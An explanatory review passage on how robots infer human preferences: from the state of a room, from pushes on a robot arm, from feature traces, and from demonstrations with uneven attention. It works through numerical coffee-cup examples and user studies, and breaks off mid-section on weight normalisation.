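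The 2019 method needs a complete model of how actions change the world, a handwritten list of features, and a world small enough for the program to go through every state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this with neural networks. One network turns each state into 30 numbers, which are used as the features. A second predicts which action came just before a state, and a third predicts the state before that action. The program simulates backwards from s₀, then forwards again under its current guess at the reward, and adjusts the weights by the difference in features.

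The agent has to learn the features from other data, such as recordings of random movement. It can't learn them from a single state, because a flexible enough reward function could fit that state by assigning it a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0.

Lindner and colleagues tested the program on simulated bodies. They trained a policy with a known reward, took between 1 and 50 states from its runs and gave the program only those. Given ten states, the program learned to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, with an average return of 6,917, against 13,236 for the original policy. A much simpler method, which ignores the past and rewards any state that resembles the observed ones, scored 6,245. The simpler method did much better at running backwards, scoring 12,829 against 7,917. Simulating the past was more useful for less obvious skills. From a single state, the program learned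 to balance the cheetah on one front leg fairly well, which the simpler method couldn't do.

On the original grid worlds, the program behaved as the 2019 method had. The simpler method failed on several of them, inferring in the battery world, for instance, that the robot should save the batteries. But these runs used the hand-written features, because a door in a grid world is just a location, and nothing leads a network to single it out. The tests of side effects therefore still depended on a person listing what might matter, and the tests with learned features covered movement skills.

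The program still needed a simulator. When the researchers replaced it with a learned model, the resulting behaviour didn't carry over to the real environment. The backward simulation was reliable for only about ten steps because its errors accumulated, and ten steps would cover little of a home's history.

The state of the world can be a poor guide to people's preferences for reasons unrelated to computing. A room may be messy because its owner has been too busy to clean it. The state of a shared house may be a compromise that none of the occupants would have chosen. People want the air to contain oxygen, but the method would not infer that preference because they did nothing to put the oxygen there.

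### When the room and the instruction disagree

Bob's room also shows why adding the two rewards is crude. If Bob asks the robot to clean, the written reward favours a tidy room, the inferred reward favours the mess, and λ determines which one wins. In their grid-world tests, Lindner and colleagues increased the weight on the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they knew the written reward was wrong.

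Shah and colleagues suggested splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was doing and the things she wanted to leave undisturbed. The robot would then adopt only the second part. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) makes a similar split but learns from demonstrations instead of a single state. It found that demonstrations of many different tasks were key to learning a meaningful shared reward.

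An agent can also remain unsure which of two rewards is correct. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) simulate a batch of runs in which a random share follow one reward and the rest follow the other, then find a single reward that would explain the whole batch. Repeating this gives a distribution of rewards. On average, following any reward from this distribution is at least as good as following the worse of the two originals.

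The robot combines this distribution with an impact penalty. It may begin an ambitious plan, but the penalty discourages any single action that would make one of the plausible rewards much harder to achieve later. In a toy kitchen, one reward is for making cake and the other is for making toast, and both start with dough. The robot should make the dough and then wait, which it usually did, although it sometimes did nothing at all. If Alice wanted pasta, making dough would be a mistake because it uses up the flour. A second version of the method allows for errors in each feature separately, so the robot saves the flour, but it gets less guidance when the two rewards agree.

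Shah's dissertation likewise treats the reward inferred from the room as a starting belief, which the robot updates as it interacts with the person.

### Learning from how people store things

Agents that look for unstated constraints in their surroundings use a similar signal, but the closest later work is on tidying. *ConSOR* (2023) describes a program that looks at how a person has already arranged some objects and places new ones to match, without being told where they go.

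Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, tested this idea on arrangements by real people. Each of 72 online workers arranged six sets of household objects in a pantry, a fridge or another storage space. The researchers removed some objects from one arrangement, and programs had to put them back where that person had placed them.

The study's own program, which uses a language model and saw both the objects still in place and the person's five other arrangements, put 59% of objects in the right place. A language model that saw one earlier arrangement but not the current one managed 44%, and ConSOR, which sees only the current arrangement, managed 37%. These figures don't clearly show how much the current arrangement helps by itself, because ConSOR lacks the general knowledge of homes that the other two get from their language models.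 When the space was already fairly full, ConSOR made about as many errors as the program that relied on one earlier arrangement.

People were also less consistent than the rules researchers had used to imitate them. One person put the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions. The 108 raters who judged the results accepted most differences in placement but objected to irrelevant objects in places with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer.

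None of these programs simulates how an arrangement came about. Even the best of them can mistake a coffee mug left in the fridge by accident for a sign of what someone prefers. Simulating the past allows for human error, but it would probably have trouble with the mug too, because it relies on a single state.

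## Corrections that point to a feature the robot lacks

Someone who pushes a robot arm usually does so for a reason, but robots have traditionally treated the push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common approach, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. If the arm is carrying a cup too high, the person has to hold it down until the task is over. Bajcsy and colleagues argued in 2017 that the arm should learn from the push, because the person wouldn't have intervened if the arm's objective had been right.

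### Learning from a push

Their arm responds in four steps:

1. Bend the planned path, ξ_R, in the direction of the push. The person pushes at one moment, but the program spreads the change smoothly over the path to get a corrected path, ξ_H.
2. Add up each feature along both paths, which gives the totals Φ(ξ_R) and Φ(ξ_H).
3. Shift the weight of every feature whose total differs.
4. Plan a new path with the new weights and follow it until the next push.

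The new weights are

w_new = w + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)],

where α sets how far one push can move them.

The rule comes from the noisily rational model. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that a person weighs the reward of the corrected path against the effort of pushing. After an approximation, the probability of a correction grows with exp(w·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]). The formula above gives the weights that best balance making the push likely against staying close to the old weights. The arm keeps a single estimate instead of a full posterior because it has to respond during the task.

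In the coffee example, the arm counts seconds taken, seconds tipped and seconds near the laptop. Suppose their weights are −1, −5 and 0, so the arm plans the six-second path that spends four seconds near the laptop. The owner pushes the arm sideways, and the corrected path matches the nine-second detour. The three totals change by +3, 0 and −4. With α = 0.2, the weights become −0.4 for time, −5 for tipping and −0.8 for the laptop. The short path now scores −5.6 and the detour −3.6, so the arm takes the detour. With α = 0.1, it would still take the short path, and the owner would have to push again.

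The push also more than halved the weight on time, although the owner is in as much of a hurry as before. People can rarely change one feature of an arm's motion without changing others. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) therefore restricts the update to the feature that the person most likely meant to correct. If the arm picks the feature that changed most, only the laptop's weight changes, and the detour still scores higher, at −9 against −9.2.

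In the 2017 user study, participants corrected the cup's angle, its height above the table and its path over a laptop. On all three tasks, they spent less effort and less time pushing an arm that learned from their pushes than one that only gave way. However, the researchers had chosen the right behaviour, shown it to the participants and given the arm the relevant features.

### When no known feature explains the push

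Suppose the arm has no laptop feature. The owner gives the same push, but the only difference the arm can measure is that the corrected path takes three seconds longer. The update changes the weight on time from −1 to −0.4, and the arm keeps going over the laptop. A second push would change the weight to +0.2. The arm would then take the detour, but only because it had learned to prefer slow trips, so it would also take longer than necessary on every other task.

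Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues give a similar example in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). A person pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The arm has no feature for distance to people, but her push also happens to lower it a little, so it learns to stay near the table. Keeping a full posterior wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the posterior covers only rewards the arm can represent.

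The robot can estimate how well the features it knows explain each push. Someone who wants to change a known feature should push in a direction that changes it efficiently. For example, a person who wants the cup lower will push down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup sinks slightly, she was probably trying to change something else.

The program first works out the smallest push, u*, that would have produced the same feature totals as the actual push, u. Then it calculates

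β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the cost of effort. This is the β of the noisily rational model, but the arm estimates it from the push instead of assuming a fixed value. A high β̂ means that the person's push was nearly as efficient as possible, given what it did to the known features. A low β̂ suggests that a feature is missing.

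As a simplified example, suppose a person can push only sideways and down, so k = 2, and let λ = 1. The arm's only feature is its height above the table. One person pushes down with a strength of 5 and unintentionally pushes sideways with a strength of 1. Another pushes sideways with a strength of 5, to move the arm away from her body, and down with a strength of 1. Both pushes have ‖u‖² = 26. The most efficient push that lowers the arm as much as the first person did has a squared strength of 25, so β̂ = 2/(2 × (26 − 25)) = 1. For the second person, it has a squared strength of 1, so β̂ = 2/(2 × (26 − 1)) = 0.04.

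The arm still needs to know what counts as low. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew whether the arm had the relevant feature in each case. From these they learned which values of β̂ are typical when the feature is present and when it is missing. For a new push, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the known features explain it. The update becomes

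w_new = w + α × p × [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)].

The factor p lies between 0 and 1 and depends mainly on that probability. It also depends on how well the new weights fit the change in features, so the program has to solve for p and the weights together. (The papers write the rule with a minus sign because their robot minimises costs.)

The table shows both updates for each of the two pushes. The weight on height starts at 0, α is 0.1, each unit of downward push lowers the height total by 1, and the values of p are invented.

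| What the person wants | Sideways push | Downward push | β̂ | p | Weight on height, plain update | Weight on height, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the cup lower | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.475 |
| Keep away from her body | 5 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.005 |

The plain update and the update with a confidence estimate hardly differ if the arm knows the relevant feature. If it lacks that feature, the plain update wrongly changes the weight a little after each push, and these errors add up. After five pushes away from the person's body, the weight reaches −0.5, the same as after one deliberate push towards the table. The person will probably push several more times if the arm misunderstands the first push. With the confidence estimate, the arm learns almost nothing false, but it still doesn't learn to keep away from the person.

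### How well the confidence estimate works

Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real seven-joint arm. In pushes recorded from 12 people, β̂ was significantly higher when the arm had the relevant feature. Pushes about missing features still changed the known features noticeably, so an arm that learned from every push would have learned things that people didn't intend to teach it.

Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. The arm either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and it either had or lacked the feature being corrected. When the feature was missing, the update with the confidence estimate brought the arm's path significantly closer to the intended one than the update without it, as measured by the features (p = 0.001). When the arm had the feature, the two updates did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the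 confidence estimate, such as having to undo their own corrections. They did not rate the arm as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted, as one would expect if the method only prevents the arm from learning the wrong thing.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports the same results for corrections and extends the idea to demonstrations. The arm calculates how likely a demonstration is under each combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. If every set of weights fits best with a very low β, none of them explains what the person did.

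Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The arm had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the arm had no feature for, confidence was low for every set of weights.

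The same request gave a different result when the demonstrators started from another position. Some people's paths around their own bodies also stayed clear of the laptop, and the program inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. Its confidence stayed low for people who moved without regard to the laptop. A known feature can therefore hide a missing one if the two usually change together, so such an arm would have difficulty interpreting corrections from an owner who always keeps the laptop next to her.

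The program can also make the opposite error and have low confidence when no feature is missing. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the arm did have. The best trajectory by the arm's formula drops straight to the table and then slides along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single natural demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt, and the program could not identify the right weights with confidence until it had all 12 demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence may mean either a missing feature or a wrong model of human behaviour, and that their method can't distinguish between the two.

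They consider a larger space of possible rewards an even bigger problem. The more rewards an arm can represent, the more likely one of them will explain any particular push by coincidence. Adding features makes omissions rarer but harder to detect, because the arm needs more input, and more varied input, to discover that no single reward explains all of it.

### Teaching the missing feature

An arm with low confidence could ignore the push, or stop and ask what the person meant. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the arm asks the person to teach it the missing feature.

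An alternative is to ask for demonstrations of the whole task and use deep inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, a neural network learns a reward directly from raw measurements, such as the positions of the arm's joints, without a list of features. But many rewards can explain a few demonstrations. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop might be protecting the laptop or might prefer curved paths. Demonstrations also have to show what matters and how much it matters at the same time. They mostly cover good states, so the network gets little data about what the person wants to avoid.

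Bobu and colleagues instead ask for feature traces. In a feature trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to a state where it is absent, and the feature weakens throughout. To teach closeness to the laptop, the owner places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights. She doesn't have to give any numbers or perform the task.

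A neural network, φ, then learns to assign a number to every state. It learns from two kinds of pairs:

- Ordered pairs: within a trace, each state should have a higher value than every later state. A trace of 30 states contains 435 such pairs.
- Endpoint pairs: all traces should start at the same high value and end at the same low value. Ten traces give 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends.

Ten traces of 30 states give 4,350 ordered pairs and 90 endpoint pairs, which is a lot of training data for a few minutes of moving a robot arm.

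The network uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards and β = 1, to get P(s ≻ s′), the probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′. Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

L = −(sum over ordered pairs of log P(s ≻ s′)) − λ × (sum over endpoint pairs of [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]).

The number λ sets the weight of the endpoints in the loss. If the network gives an earlier state 0.9 and a later one 0.2, P is about 0.67 and the pair adds 0.40 to the loss. If the values were swapped, the pair would add 1.10. For an endpoint pair, the loss is smallest when the values are equal, so that each state has a probability of 0.5. Before multiplication by λ, two starting points with equal values add 1.39, while two with values of 0.9 and 0.2 add 1.51.

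Without the endpoint pairs, the network's output could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 along one trace and from 0.4 to 0.1 along another. Both traces would be in the right order, but hovering over the laptop would count as worse on one than on the other. Because the ordered pairs greatly outnumber the endpoint pairs, the researchers repeated each endpoint pair several times in the data and gave it extra weight.

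Some features don't suit a trace that runs from the maximum to zero. For example, if passing between two objects is only somewhat bad, a trace that starts there should begin below the maximum. In such cases, the person can say roughly how strong the feature is at the start or end of the trace.

Once the network has learned the feature, the arm adds it to its list with a weight of 0. It then returns to the push it could not explain and applies the ordinary update, changing only the new feature's weight. In the coffee example, if the learned feature matches "seconds near the laptop", the push changes the feature's total by −4 and its weight becomes −0.8. The arm then takes the detour, and its weight on time stays at −1.

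### Tests with an expert

The researchers first tried the method on the real arm, with traces from someone who knew how the algorithm worked. The expert taught six features:

- height above the table
- how upright the cup is
- closeness to a laptop
- closeness to a laptop that would stand somewhere else during the test
- closeness to a person, with more space in front than at the sides
- being above either of two objects or, less seriously, passing between them

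The learned features were much more accurate than an untrained network when compared with the correct formulas at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Most of the features improved with more traces, and four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The feature involving two objects was the hardest to learn, and the network learned its general shape but not the details.

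The network also had help in learning from raw measurements. It received the exact positions of the objects. Networks trained on positions and angles together learned accidental correlations between them, so the main results come from networks that saw only the relevant kind of measurement. An automatic method chose correctly between positions and angles about 85% of the time. The two-object feature improved when the researchers cut the input from 27 numbers to the nine that mattered. Narrowing the input in these ways still required someone to know roughly what kind of feature was missing.

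In the comparison with deep inverse reinforcement learning, the arm started with two features, the cup's angle and one other, and lacked a third, which was the laptop, the table or the person. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and one known feature, and ignored the cup's angle. The method being compared received up to ten traces and a push. Deep inverse reinforcement learning received up to ten demonstrations, which contained more states on average than the traces, and it could also use the known features.

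Feature traces produced a reward closer to the true one than deep inverse reinforcement learning did, for every amount of data. Their error fell steadily as the number of traces increased, whereas the other method's error showed no such trend and depended heavily on which demonstrations it received. When the researchers planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and end points, the paths based on feature traces also scored better on the true reward.

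The comparison favours feature traces because the true reward was a weighted sum of a few features, which is the form built into the method, while the neural network had to learn that form. Ten demonstrations are also very few for a neural network, and Bobu and colleagues accept that the gap might close with more. But a home robot's owner won't want to give hundreds of demonstrations, so ten is a reasonable number to test.

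### Tests with other people

A user study then tested whether people who didn't know the algorithm could teach features. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the 12 participants dragged a simulated arm with a cursor. They practised on one feature, then gave ten traces each for the table, the laptop and the space around a person.

The 12 participants' features were somewhat less accurate than the expert's, but much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference from the expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with only 12 people, this is weak evidence that there is no difference. Several participants said they knew which traces to give but found it frustrating to draw them with a mouse. All 12 had a technical background, so the study doesn't show how people without one would do.

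The researchers next used these features to learn whole rewards, setting the weights from an expert's pushes. Although the features were only rough versions of the right ones, the results were still better than those of deep inverse reinforcement learning, which had a few expert demonstrations on the real arm.

This advantage disappeared when participants had to teach the arm every feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) started with an arm that had no features and a true reward that depended on one, two or three. The arm learned each feature from up to ten traces, then learned the weights from one to three demonstrations. The comparison method, deep inverse reinforcement learning, received 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. With an expert's traces, the arm planned paths as good as the comparison method's when the reward depended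 only on the table, and better ones when it depended on two or three features. With participants' traces from the simulator, it had no reliable advantage, probably because the errors in several rough features combine, whereas an arm that lacks only one feature can rely on the others. The evidence therefore supports using the method to repair a mostly complete list of features more than to build one.

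### What the person has to know and show

The arm asks for traces only after somebody pushes it and the known features fail to explain the push. If the owner never notices the arm passing over the laptop, they won't push it, and it won't ask. When an owner neglects a feature the arm already has, a different remedy is needed.

Bobu and colleagues assume that people who have just corrected a robot arm know what they were correcting. This seems reasonable when the correction concerns a laptop, but the study didn't test it, because the researchers told participants which features to teach. People may find it harder to work out why a movement bothered them. Someone might push the arm away because it was near her face, moving fast or holding a knife, and each reason calls for different traces.

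The person teaching the robot must also be able to show the feature by moving the arm. Closeness to an object is easy to show. Slowing down near objects is harder because the person has to vary the arm's speed as well as its position. Bobu and colleagues say that comfort may be too abstract for people to teach at all, and that strict limits are also awkward because they have no gradual decline to trace. Traces also begin in the states that the person most wants to avoid. The expert taught the arm to keep a cup upright by starting with the cup upside down, and to respect personal space by starting right in front of the person. This is acceptable with an empty cup and a slow arm, but it would be too dangerous for teaching a car about pedestrians.

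The person teaches the arm one feature at a time. If a single push corrects for both the laptop and someone beside it, the arm asks for traces of one missing feature and attributes the whole correction to that feature. She would need to push again to reveal the other missing feature, and the arm might still not detect it if the two features usually change together.

### Features from language models

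These experiments date from 2017 to 2022. Now that language models can write reward functions, many missing features are easier to add. An owner who can say "keep away from the laptop" may not need to give ten traces, because a language model could plausibly write the feature, provided the arm can locate the laptop. The correct feature in the trace experiments was a short formula, 0.3 metres minus the arm's horizontal distance to the laptop, or zero if the arm was farther away than that.

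Traces should still be useful when a preference is easier to show than to describe. For the personal-space feature, the arm had to stay three times as far from the front of a person as from the side. Few people would think to say this, but they could show it by leading the arm farther away in one direction than in another. Even when people describe a feature in words, the robot still needs a sensor that can measure it.

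Bobu and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an arm could use the confidence estimate to decide whether to accept a newly learned feature, by checking whether the enlarged list now explains what the person did. The same check could apply to features that a language model writes as code. If the owner's sideways push still looks inefficient after the model has added a laptop feature, she was probably not thinking about the laptop.

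## Finding neglected features and asking about them

A robot arm can have a feature for distance to the laptop and still not learn reliably whether that distance matters. Suppose the coffee owner demonstrates the task ten times by guiding the arm across the table. The cup stays level every time, but the distance to the laptop varies. The owner may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too busy watching the cup. Most methods that learn from demonstrations assume the owner doesn't care and give the distance a low weight.

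### Attention as a separate number

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the two possibilities by giving each feature its own β. The usual noisily rational model has a single β for the person's reliability. In their version, the probability of a demonstration ξ is

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(ξ)).

The weight wᵢ still measures how much the person cares about a feature, while βᵢ measures how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. A low βᵢ may mean that the person wasn't paying attention to the feature, that the movement was hard to control, or that the feature was barely relevant to the demonstrations, for example because the laptop was at the far edge of the table.

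As with a single β, only the product of β and w affects behaviour, but now each feature has its own product. When a feature's β is 0, every weight on it predicts the same behaviour. The table applies this to the coffee arm's two paths, the six-second one over the laptop and the nine-second one around it. The owner's β for time is 0.5 in every row.

| Owner | Laptop weight | β for the laptop | Chance of choosing the long path |
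|---|---|---|---|
| Cares and pays attention | −2 | 0.5 | 92% |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Cares but isn't paying attention | −2 | 0 | 18% |
| Cares enormously but isn't paying attention | −200 | 0 | 18% |

The robot can't tell the last three owners apart, however many demonstrations they give in the same frame of mind.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the process that turns wants into actions. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reveal which reward function is right, because someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it, and the two descriptions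 are about equally simple. An observer therefore has to assume something about how people act to infer what they want.

Answers to questions are behaviour too, so this result still applies when a robot asks questions. Asking helps only if the robot also assumes something about the answers. Merker and colleagues assume that people attend to a feature when the robot asks them to.

Economists face the same ambiguity in surveys, where they call it attribute non-attendance. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, asked 404 health workers to choose between jobs that differed in six attributes, including salary and workload. A simple model, in which everyone who considers an attribute gives it the same weight, implied that all the community health workers had ignored salary and that 70% had ignored the quality of the facility.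 A model that let weights differ between people fitted the data better and put both figures at 0%. The simple model had apparently classified workers who cared only a little about an attribute as ignoring it.

In the better model, an estimated 68% of the community health workers still ignored workload. Among administrators, the estimated share who ignored a job's effect on local health even rose, from 34% to 100%. Estimates of inattention can evidently change a great deal with the assumptions about how tastes vary.

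### Looking for scatter

Merker and colleagues look for neglected features in the spread of the demonstrations. Someone who is watching the cup's angle will keep it within a narrow range, whereas a feature that nobody is controlling will tend to vary more. Their method has five steps:

1. Ask a language model which features a typical person would care about in this task, and drop the rest.
2. Measure how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
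3. Compare that variation with the demonstrations of simulated people who did or didn't attend to the feature.
4. Tell the person which features are in doubt and ask for new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. Learn one set of weights from the old and new demonstrations, allowing for the difference in attention.

The measure of variation is the sample variance. Suppose that in five demonstrations the arm passes 10, 20, 25, 40 and 55 centimetres from the laptop, while the cup tilts by 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 degrees. The variances are about 313 and 1, but they have different units, so the robot can't conclude from them alone that the owner neglected the laptop.

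For comparison, the program simulates a demonstrator for each of the 16 possible sets of features that a person could attend to when there are four features. It repeatedly draws ten demonstrations from each demonstrator and records the variance of every feature. This gives two distributions of variance per feature, one from demonstrators who attend to it and one from those who don't.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set U of neglected features:

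P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) × (the product, over all features, of the probability of the observed variance if U is right).

Suppose a variance like the owner's is six times as common among simulated people who ignored the laptop as among those who paid attention to it. If the robot initially put the probability that the owner ignored the laptop at 50%, it now puts it at 6/7, or about 86%. The robot picks the most probable set of neglected features and asks about them.

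The test relies on demonstrations varying more in the features a person neglects, which they may not do. An owner who habitually takes the same shortcut over the laptop produces little variation, so the laptop looks like a feature they were controlling. The same happens if every demonstration takes place far from the laptop, unless the simulated demonstrations had the same restriction. The calculation also treats the variances of different features as independent, given which features the person attended to. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice.

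The language model filters out irrelevant features, which also vary. An owner who has no opinion about the apple on the table will pass it at varying distances, and questions about it would waste their time. In the tests, GPT-5.2 kept a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome.

This filter relies partly on what people in general care about instead of what this owner cares about. If the bowl on the table is an heirloom, the filter will probably discard it, and the robot will never ask about it. The robot will still ask about an old laptop, even if the owner doesn't mind the arm passing over it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a later version could first ask whether a feature matters and only then request demonstrations. That seems worthwhile, because a helpful person asked to show how to handle the laptop may well steer around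 it even if they don't mind.

### Using the new demonstrations

The robot uses a fixed template to say "I am uncertain how to handle" the feature and ask for a demonstration that focuses on it. The old and new demonstrations then get opposite values of β.

| | Cup angle | Height | Distance to person | Distance to laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations | High | High | High | Low |
| New demonstrations | Low | Low | Low | High |

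The program searches for a single set of weights that makes both sets of demonstrations likely. The laptop's weight then comes mostly from the new demonstrations and the other weights mostly from the old ones. If the program pooled all the demonstrations with equal β, it would wrongly infer indifference to the laptop from the scattered laptop distances in the old set, and indifference to spills from any carelessness about the cup in the new set.

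Separating the evidence has a drawback when the low β is close to zero, because neither set of demonstrations then shows how the owner would trade distance from the laptop against a level cup. The balance between the two depends on assuming that the owner was as careful about the laptop in the new demonstrations as about the cup in the old ones. If the owner was twice as careful about the laptop, its weight will come out too large.

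### Simulated and real demonstrators

In the simulations, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot asked about. The researchers scored each learned reward by using it to pick the best 20 trajectories from a test set and averaging those trajectories' true reward.

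When the demonstrator had ignored the cup's angle, the person or the laptop, the method recovered the true reward faster than requests about randomly chosen features did. Neglecting a feature doesn't always lead to bad behaviour, though. When the demonstrator had ignored height, the score was high from the start because paths that did well on the other three features also happened to stay near the table. The method still matched or beat random requests when four irrelevant objects were added to the feature list.

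Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. Before giving new demonstrations, they got no guidance, watched the arm perform the task as it had learned it so far, or were told which feature it was uncertain about. The program combined each person's new demonstrations with a fixed initial set and measured the change in the score, on a scale where 1 equals the full range of true rewards in the test set.

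| What people got before demonstrating | Mean change in score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The name of the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The explanation was significantly better than either alternative, though all three changes are small. Without it, three more demonstrations slightly worsened the learned reward.

The result depends on the values of β. The program used the opposite values only for people who had heard an explanation, because only then was there reason to assume what they were attending to. When it gave all demonstrations equal β, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When it used the opposite values in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), although the explanation condition still did slightly better.

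So most of the measured gain came from how the robot used the demonstrations. People who heard that the robot was uncertain about the laptop hardly moved farther from it on average, with a mean distance score of 0.380 compared with 0.378 without guidance. Their handling of everything else changed more. When the robot asked about distance to the person, participants' average laptop distances were over three times as spread out as without guidance. A program designed on the assumption that people take equal care with every feature would misinterpret demonstrations like these.

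Participants also differed in how they understood the request. Some showed what they considered a safe working distance and came closer to the object than before. Others moved as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour, but the picture would have to avoid giving away what the robot is meant to learn.

The explanation didn't significantly reduce people's reported workload. Five of the 12 people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. One person who liked watching found it easier to make a small change to an existing path. But people who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it was getting wrong.

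### Asking for comparisons instead

Asking for more demonstrations means asking the person to show a feature they have already had trouble showing. In their follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues proposed that the robot should produce two trajectories itself and ask the person to choose between them.

Starting from demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons is an older idea, which *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) developed for robots. The trouble is that a robot that takes careless demonstrations at face value starts with a misleading posterior. Merker and colleagues correct it before asking anything. They summarise the posterior as a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean and a spread for the weights, then treat three kinds of feature differently:

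| Kind of feature | What the robot does with its belief about the weight |
|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | Keeps the estimate and its spread |
| Underspecified | Erases the estimate and treats all possible weights as equally likely |
| Irrelevant, according to a language model | Concentrates the belief near zero |

The language model judges each feature ten times. The more often it votes "irrelevant", the more tightly the robot holds the weight near zero.

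The robot chooses its question using the information-gain rule that Mindermann and colleagues applied to comparisons of reward functions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) had applied the same rule to trajectories. An earlier rule chose the question expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards, regardless of how hard it was to answer. If a robot were learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, that rule might have it ask whether the person preferred 4.9 or 5.1. The question divides the possible speeds in half, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a comparison of two identical trajectories would get the highest possible score under the earlier rule.

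When the robot scores questions by information gain, a choice between identical trajectories scores zero because the person could only answer at random. The robot can also subtract a penalty for the person's time from each question's score, and should stop asking when even the best question scores below zero.

The coffee example shows why the correction to the posterior matters. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the laptop matters, with a weight of −2. It then sees the owner, who is watching only the cup, choose the short path once. If the robot treats this as an attentive choice, with β = 0.5, its estimate of the chance that the laptop matters falls to about 2%. Asking the owner to compare the two paths then appears to be worth only 0.04 bits, so the robot will probably ask about something else. Even if it asks and the owner picks the long path, the estimate rises only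 to about 11%.

If the robot instead recognises that the laptop is underspecified and resets the probability to 50%, the same question is worth 0.46 bits, and the same answer raises the probability to 84%. The robot doesn't need a special rule directing it to neglected features, because most of its remaining uncertainty is about them.

Merker and colleagues tested this in the coffee scene and in a second scene, where the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. They tried every choice of one or two neglected features, for 20 cases in all. After five questions, the corrected starting belief led to a score 13.0% higher on average than the standard one, the posterior from the demonstrations. After ten, the advantage was 11.3%. The largest advantage in any case was 30.8%, well above what a user could typically expect. It came after four questions, when the simulated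 demonstrator had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Most of the benefit seems to come from erasing misleading evidence. A version that only pushed irrelevant weights towards zero did better than the standard method but worse than the full method. Summarising the posterior as a Gaussian without correcting it did worse than the standard method. Erasing evidence did harm when the robot wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as underspecified, because it discarded good information and scored lower until the answers made up for the loss.

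### Losing the balance between features

The robot can also name the doubtful feature before each comparison, as it did when asking for demonstrations. It then assumes that the person judges the two trajectories by that feature alone, and sets β to zero for all the others. In the simulations with one neglected feature, this improved the learned reward over the first few questions, but its score then declined.

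The decline comes from how the robot represents the weights. It limits their overall length, √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²), to 1. Suppose the owner's true weights for the four coffee features all have size 0.5, so that their length is exactly 1. The robot asks only about the laptop, and the answers consistently favour the path farther from it. A larger laptop weight makes such consistent answers more likely, so the estimate grows. If it reaches 0.9, the other three weights can be no larger than about 0.25 each:

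√(0.9² + 3 × 0.25²) ≈ 1.

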